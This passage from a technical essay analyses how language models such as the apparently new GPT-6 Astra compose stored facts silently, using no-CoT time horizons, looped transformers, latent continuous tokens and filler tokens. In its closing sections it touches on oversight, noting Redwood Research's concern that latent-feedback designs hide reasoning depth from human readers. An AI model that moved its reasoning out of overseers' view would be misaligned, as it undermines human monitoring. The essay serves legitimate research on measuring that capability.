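| An element, starting from Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| The meaning of a coded message | 0% | 0% | 20 |

The four questions about an element form a small experiment because they all end with the same steps. In the first, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and find the element with that atomic number. The second replaces "Belgrade" with a description of it as the national capital farthest down the Danube. The third also describes the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and the fourth also describes Ulm as Einstein's birth city.

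Astra's accuracy fell from 100% to 20% as the chain grew from three steps to six. The difference between 70% and 62% is small enough to be chance. The last drop, from 62% to 20%, probably came from the extra step rather than missing knowledge, because Einstein's birthplace is a famous fact. Astra therefore still seems to have a limit on serial lookups, but a higher one than Sol's. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

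These scores count every wrong answer, including any where the model didn't know one of the facts, so they don't measure the compositionality gap. Sol's 30% on the Belgrade question could mean that it rarely composes the steps, or that it often fails to recall the airport's name. Repeating a question 20 times shows how consistently the model answers it, but doesn't make 24 prompts representative of multi-hop questions in general. Subramani himself calls the test unsystematic.

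He first suspected contamination, meaning that Astra might have trained on the problems in earlier tests. He now thinks this is unlikely for his own questions, because he invented many of them. A model could still skip some steps if its training text connected two distant parts of a chain, as Yang and colleagues showed for simpler questions. But to explain the results, skipping would have to happen on many prompts, and much more often in Astra than in Sol.

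Subramani leans towards looping as an explanation. A looped model can retrieve facts from its early layers several times, and a hidden state can carry far more information from one pass to the next than a single written token can. He finds greater general intelligence an unsatisfying alternative, because some specific mechanism must let the model perform more hidden steps.

His objection is fair, but better pretraining could supply such a mechanism without any loop. It might store second copies of more facts in the upper layers, or represent bridge entities in a form that later layers can use more easily. Zhang and colleagues, and separately Venuto and Venuto, made improvements of this kind in small transformers by changing only the training. A larger model could also store more relations that combine two hops into one.

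### How long a problem Astra can solve silently

Other tests measure silent reasoning by time instead of hops. Redwood Research defines a model's no-CoT time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model solves half the time without a chain of thought. To estimate it, researchers fit a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

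Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%.

Redwood Research found that the horizon doubled about every 373 days (95% range 167 to 691) across models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, which reached about three minutes. If the trend continued, models would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

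Astra appears to be far above this trend. In results OpenAI published in the system card, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That 8.6-fold increase, about three doublings, would have taken more than three years at the earlier rate. The institute warned that contamination may have inflated Astra's figure.

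*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* ran Astra on 37 of Redwood Research's benchmarks and shows how uncertain a single estimate of the horizon is. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, so the suite had too few hard tasks to locate Astra's limit. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted horizon was 2.5 hours, with a 95% range from 13 minutes to no upper limit. The fitted curve was so flat (k = 0.276) that Astra's success rate was already down to 80% on one-minute tasks.

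To get a more usable estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the saturated benchmarks instead gave 9.2 minutes. A commenter objected that nothing in the data supports the assumed zeros, and that Astra might succeed on about half of new tasks lasting two to four hours. The commenter would conclude only that the horizon, if Astra has a meaningful one, is probably above eight minutes.

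The separate benchmarks are more informative than the combined horizon:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| N-hop lookup | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

Astra answered lookup questions with up to ten hops perfectly, but the post doesn't specify whether the facts were in the prompt or in the model's weights. The difference matters because Sanford and colleagues' construction needs only five layers for ten hops when the prompt contains everything, but it doesn't carry over easily to stored facts. Astra had trouble at around five or six steps on Subramani's questions, which do rely on stored facts.

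The gains are also uneven. Astra improved much less on Sudoku and KenKen than on N-hop lookup or causal reasoning, even though these puzzles require many dependent steps. If extra serial steps were the only change, we might expect a larger improvement on the puzzles. More practice with particular kinds of problem, or better ways of representing them, could explain the unevenness more easily. But the puzzles may need so many steps that even a much deeper model would fail most of them.

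### Why comparing Astra and Sol can't isolate looping

Comparing Sol with Astra doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because OpenAI also changed the training. The system card mentions improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. It presents them as alignment improvements, but they still mean that the two models learned from different material. Pachocki's explanation also includes better pretraining in general. Any of these changes could affect which facts a model can combine.

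Even the difference in depth is unknown, because Pachocki compared OpenAI's present models with GPT-4, not with each other. His statement would be true if one model had half of GPT-4's depth and another had twice as much, which would make the second four times as deep as the first.

A modest increase in depth might also matter more than it seems to. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate from the research on time horizons that 1.3 times as many layers goes with a doubled horizon. If that relation held, a model with twice as many layers would have a horizon

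2^(log 2 / log 1.3) ≈ 6.2

times as long, which is not far from the 8.6-fold difference between Sol and Astra. But the estimate comes from comparing open models, where deeper ones also tend to have more parameters, and the essay's author has little confidence in the exact figure. The author also expects an extra pass to add less than the same number of new layers. The calculation shows that "within a factor of two" doesn't exclude a large effect of depth, but it can't tell us whether depth had one.

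A convincing test would train a looped language model and an ordinary one of the same effective depth on the same text, holding some facts out of every sentence that combines facts. Researchers would then give both models SOCRATES-style questions and count only those where a model knows each fact. If the looped model did better on the held-out facts, layer sharing would be the likely reason. Ouro's weights are open, so a simpler first step would be to check whether a bridge entity appears in one pass and the answer in a later one, as Kohli and colleagues found in their small models.

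## Do continuous latent tokens and filler tokens add the missing serial steps?

Continuous latent tokens add serial steps, but filler tokens don't. A continuous latent token is a hidden state that a model takes as its next input in place of a word, so it gives the model another pass through all its layers. A filler token only gives the model another position to compute on, at the same depth. Both can raise accuracy, but most experiments on latent tokens supply the facts in the prompt, so they are weak evidence about combining stored facts.

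### A hidden state in place of a word

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Coconut skips the word that an ordinary language model would take as its next input:

ordinary: next input = embedding of the chosen word

Coconut: next input = final hidden state

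A marker after the question starts this latent mode, and another marker ends it after a fixed number of latent tokens. The model then answers in words. With one latent token, it could complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" as follows:

1. The model reads the question and retrieves John Lennon at the opening marker. The final hidden state there encodes him.
2. That state enters the first layer at the next position. Attention brings in the relation "spouse" from the question, and the layers retrieve Yoko Ono.
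3. At the closing marker, the model collects the result and outputs her name.

As in a looped transformer, the second lookup starts at the bottom of the stack, so one copy of each fact is enough.

Hao and colleagues first train the model to answer with a full written chain of thought. At each later stage, they replace one more written step with one or two latent tokens, until no written steps remain. The training loss covers only the words that follow the latent tokens, so a latent token need not encode the step it replaced.

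For a model with L layers, n extra tokens before the answer allow a longest chain of computations of

latent tokens: (n + 1) × L layers

filler tokens: L layers

With 32 layers and six extra tokens, the model can run 224 layers in series using latent tokens, but only 32 using filler. It can process all the filler positions at the same time, because it doesn't need the result at one dot to know that the next token is also a dot. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls the intermediate states of an ordinary transformer "depth-frozen", because they can't be passed to lower layers. If the model finds John Lennon in layer 20, adding 300 more dots won't make that result available to layer 10.

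Redwood Research's measure of hidden serial depth resets at each written word but accumulates across successive latent tokens. The 80-layer model in the earlier example has a depth of about 6,880 per forward pass, so 1,000 latent tokens would give it a hidden depth of nearly 7 million.

### What extra tokens allow in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that the power of written reasoning depends on how fast its length can grow with the length n of the prompt:

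| Written tokens before the answer | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| about log n | at most the problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| about n | at least every problem that a finite-state machine can solve |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The results in the last two rows assume slightly idealised forms of attention and normalisation. In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a general computer, and writes one token for each of the machine's steps.

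The result for finite-state machines applies to long chains of facts. A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. If the entities are the states and the relations are the inputs, the stored facts are the table. A transformer that writes one entity for each relation can therefore follow a chain of any length. If TC0 is smaller than the next class up, as is usually assumed, a transformer with a fixed number of layers that must answer immediately can't do this for every set of facts.

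The theorem covers written words, but a hidden state determines which word the model would have chosen, so a suitably built latent model could presumably compute at least as much as one that writes words.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that a fixed-depth transformer with a polynomial number of filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Researchers already knew that filler tokens couldn't take it beyond TC0, but the proof newly established that these tokens let it solve every problem in the class.

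Their construction uses the blank tokens as storage. Suppose the model must decide whether any two words in a ten-word prompt satisfy some condition. There are 100 ordered pairs, so the model can check each pair at its own blank token. In a prompt of n words, a condition with k unknown positions takes n^k blank tokens, and each level of nesting in the condition takes another layer. More blank tokens let the model consider more possibilities at once, but they don't let it do more steps in a row. Adding loops provides those extra steps, as the extra layers did in their construction for connectivity.

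*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that such results hold under many assumptions about the architecture, though numerical precision and depth affect them.

### Several search paths in one state

A latent token can also hold several possible next steps at once, whereas a written word commits the model to one. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studied this with networks of one-way links. The prompt lists the links, a starting point and two candidate points, and the model has to pick the candidate that can be reached from the starting point.

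They proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the problem with D latent tokens, where D is the greatest number of steps between any two connected points. After c latent tokens, the state is

state(c) = (sum of the embeddings of all points within c steps) / √(number of those points)

Suppose A links to B and C, and C links to D. The first latent token is (A + B + C)/√3 and the second is (A + B + C + D)/2.

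At each step, the first layer copies the two ends of each link to one position. The second layer attends to every link that starts at a point already in the sum and adds the point at its other end. A feed-forward network then removes noise and evens out the weights. At the end, the model checks which candidate is in the sum.

The best known method using written words takes on the order of n² tokens for n points, and D is less than n. But Zhu, Hao and colleagues didn't prove that written reasoning needs that many, so the true advantage of continuous tokens may be smaller.

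They also trained a two-layer transformer on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that Hao and colleagues built from similar networks. With latent tokens, it solved nearly all the puzzles that take three or four steps. It solved about 75% both with written reasoning and with none, while guessing would solve 50%. A 12-layer model with written reasoning solved 83%. The latent tokens resembled the reachable points more than the unreachable ones, as the proof suggests. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) attributes this to a limit on how strongly training favours any one local step, and says this limit keeps several paths open.

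The "Imagine" question has only one path, so there is nothing to search. The proof also relies on the prompt listing the links, which lets attention follow many of them at once. If the links are stored facts instead, the feed-forward networks would have to look up several entities from a single mixed state, which the proof doesn't cover.

### How much the added depth contributes

Hao and colleagues included controls that separate the latent tokens from the staged training. All the models in this table started from GPT-2:

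| Training | School mathematics (GSM8k) | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Full written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, with filler tokens | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, with no extra tokens | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Latent tokens, without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On ProsQA, staged training accounts for nearly all of the improvement. After staged training, GPT-2 solved 95.5% of puzzles that take up to six steps, with no extra tokens and no change to its architecture. So it already had enough layers for these puzzles, but training on answers alone hadn't taught it how to solve them. Zhu, Hao and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a two-layer model trained in stages without latent tokens, so we can't tell from it how much of their result came from the latent tokens.

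On mathematics, Coconut scored ten percentage points higher than a model trained in the same stages with filler tokens. The added depth may explain the gap, but so may the extra information that a hidden state carries. Coconut's lead over models with no extra tokens also depends on how well researchers remove the written steps from those models' training. The method by Deng, Choi and Shieber, which removes the steps more gradually, scored 30.0%.

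### Do latent tokens work through the steps in order?

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) examines the internal computations of small three-layer transformers trained with CODI, another latent method. CODI trains one model both to write out its reasoning and to answer after a fixed number of latent tokens. It also trains the model to have similar hidden states just before the answer in both modes.

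The task is to start with a number, then repeatedly multiply by the next number, add 1 and take the remainder after dividing by 50. For the sequence 9, 8, 3, the first step gives 9 × 8 + 1 = 73, which leaves 23. The second gives 23 × 3 + 1 = 70, which leaves 20. The intermediate result, 23, corresponds to the bridge entity.

On two-step problems, Liang and Pan could read the intermediate number from all six latent tokens. They changed the second number in the sequence, then restored the original hidden states one position at a time. Restoring the state at the opening marker brought accuracy back to as much as 100%. Restoring the first latent token recovered about 80% and the second about 70%, but restoring the later ones recovered nothing. The model had apparently computed the intermediate number before it used any latent tokens, so its ordinary layers were enough for two steps.

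On three-step problems, both intermediate numbers were readable, but with four or more steps, only the last one or two were. On 31-step problems, varying the number of latent tokens from 1 to 20 didn't reliably make the model work through more steps.

Accuracy depended heavily on the divisor. These figures cover sequences of all lengths up to the maximum of 32:

| Divisor | Written reasoning | Latent tokens | Answers only |
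|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 9% | 5% |
| 47 (prime) | 91% | 8% | 2% |
| 48 | 100% | 91% | 46% |
| 50 | 100% | 44% | 26% |

Liang and Pan attribute the difference to how much of the sequence affects the answer. With a divisor of 50, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders, so most information about the earlier numbers is lost, and the model can often work out the answer from the last few steps. With a prime divisor, no multiplication in the task loses information, so every earlier number matters. The model reached only 29% with the prime 43 even when it wrote out its reasoning, so tasks with prime divisors are also harder to learn in general.

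Kohli and colleagues had to remove a similar shortcut from their test of long chains. In both cases, a model could skip most of the steps a question was meant to require and still answer it. The extra depth of latent tokens helps only if training teaches the model to use it for successive steps.

### Why latent reasoning falls behind in larger models

Early latent methods matched written reasoning in small models but not in larger ones. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, measured this on school mathematics and proposed a looped method called LOTUS:

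| Model | Answers only | Earlier latent method | LOTUS | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 19.1% | 42.6% | 44.1% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 28.8% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 38.3% | 62.3% | 70.0% | 71.5% |

The earlier method is CODI with an added decoder that trains each latent token to encode its step. Fan, Svete and Lee attribute the gap to the weak training signals in latent methods. Written reasoning gives the model a correct word to predict at every position. Latent methods usually provide a less direct target, so the hidden states can drift away from encoding useful steps.

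LOTUS places 150 latent positions between the question and the answer and runs the model over all of them six times. It trains each position to predict one word of the written solution after the last pass. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 70.0% with these word targets and 63.3% without them, only slightly above the earlier method, so most of the improvement came from the targets. But the loop supplies the serial steps that let the positions improve their results together.

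Fan, Svete and Lee also varied the number of passes and the number of positions separately, training a new 3-billion-parameter model for each setting. With 150 positions, accuracy rose from 14.6% with two passes to 52.6% with four and 70.0% with six. With six passes, accuracy rose from 49.7% with six positions to 67.5% with 30 and 70.0% with 150.

These figures suggest both depth and width help, but they don't measure how much of each the problems require. The two-pass model does more computation than a model that answers directly, yet it scored far below that model's 38.3%. This must be because it failed to learn a good method, not because it had too few steps. Using fewer positions also reduces the number of words the model trains on, so that comparison doesn't isolate width.

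### Keeping the word and the state

Wang, Cai and colleagues feed back both the chosen word and the final hidden state. Their full-bandwidth transformer combines them as

next input = (W × final state) ⊙ gate(word)

where W is a learned matrix, the gate turns the word into a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A word from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, and a hidden state can carry far more. Their models with 1 billion parameters matched or approached ordinary ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and often wrote shorter reasoning. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) extends the design by also feeding back the outputs of individual layers.

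Wang, Cai and colleagues point out that this doesn't increase the total serial depth of generating a text, since each written word already starts another forward pass. Their point is compatible with Redwood Research's concern about the design, because the design hides more of that depth from readers.

The feedback can't help with the "Imagine" question if the model reads the prompt once and answers immediately, because the model produces the first word of its answer before feeding anything back. But Wang, Cai and colleagues also allow a second pass over the prompt, in which each position receives the final state from the position before it. The state at "Imagine", which may encode John Lennon, would then enter the first layer at "is", providing the missing serial step much as a loop does.

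### Which tests need stored facts

None of the latent-token experiments described above isolates the task of looking up two stored facts in sequence. In the ProsQA puzzles and Zhu, Hao and colleagues' networks, the prompt contains every link. In school mathematics problems, the prompt contains the quantities, though the model needs arithmetic and some general knowledge from its weights.

Liang and Pan's task involves more stored knowledge than it seems to. For a divisor of 50, the model has to learn the result for each of 50 × 49 = 2,450 pairs of current and next number. Each pair resembles a fact that leads from one entity to another. But the random training sequences repeat the same pairs, so the task resembles the easier controlled test, in which the model combines familiar facts in new ways.

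*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also examines Coconut and CODI on CommonsenseQA, a dataset of questions that require everyday knowledge. The dataset doesn't control for which facts the model has composed before, so it can't test systematic generalisation.

Looped transformers provide the closest evidence because, like Coconut, they feed a final hidden state back into the first layer. Fu and colleagues' plain loop mostly failed on unfamiliar entities because the state for the bridge entity differed too much from the embedding of its name. Coconut may fail in the same way on facts that its training questions never combine, but this is a prediction based on a related design.

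The evidence on filler tokens is more direct. Filler tokens raised the accuracy of both DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on Brauer and colleagues' letter task, which requires two dependent steps and at least one stored fact.

### How filler could help with two hops

Filler may help because it gives the model more positions that can attend to the whole question. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", only the last two words, "Imagine" and "is", can do so. The explanations below are conjectures about how a model could use the extra positions.

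One possibility is that the model looks up the second fact before it has finished the first lookup. Suppose again that layer 20 holds the fact about the performer and layer 10 the fact about the spouse:

1. Each dot represents a different possible performer, and layer 10 retrieves that person's spouse.
2. At the last position, layer 20 identifies John Lennon.
3. In a layer above, attention finds the dot for John Lennon and copies the name of his spouse.

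This gets around the order of storage without adding depth or a second copy of any fact. Like Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, it uses width, with one token for each possible value of an unknown. But the model needs a dot for every candidate. With only 300 dots, it would first have to narrow down the possible performers of "Imagine", so filler should help most when a question has few plausible bridge entities.

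Another possibility is that a dot is a better place to store the bridge entity. At an ordinary word, the hidden state is also used to predict the next token, and Zhang and Chen found that this could interfere with composition in small looped models. In a row of dots, the next token is easy to predict, so more of the state can encode John Lennon.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by reading the hidden states at the dots. Different dots should encode different performers, each along with that performer's spouse, if the first explanation is right, while many of the dots should encode John Lennon if the second is.

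Neither explanation would help much with a long chain, where the number of candidates can multiply at every hop. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, whom Hao and colleagues cite, found that filler works well for problems a model can solve largely in parallel.

### Is there a limit per forward pass?

Each latent token adds another forward pass, so a model that succeeds with latent tokens could still be limited in what it can do in one pass. Its success supports such a limit only if a comparable model fails without the extra passes. On ProsQA, GPT-2 succeeded without them after staged training, so the earlier failures came from the training method. On mathematics, the model without latent tokens did worse, but that could be because it learned less well, not because one pass can't compute the answer.

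If latent tokens clearly helped on two-hop questions, that would show that training finds a solution more easily when the second lookup can start at the first layer. It wouldn't prove an expressive limit, because there are weights that can perform a two-layer lookup.

Filler tokens are a better test of depth because they leave the number of layers unchanged. If a model can combine two facts only with filler, it already has enough layers. Its failure without filler could come from a limit on width, meaning how much it can compute at the few positions that can attend to the whole question.
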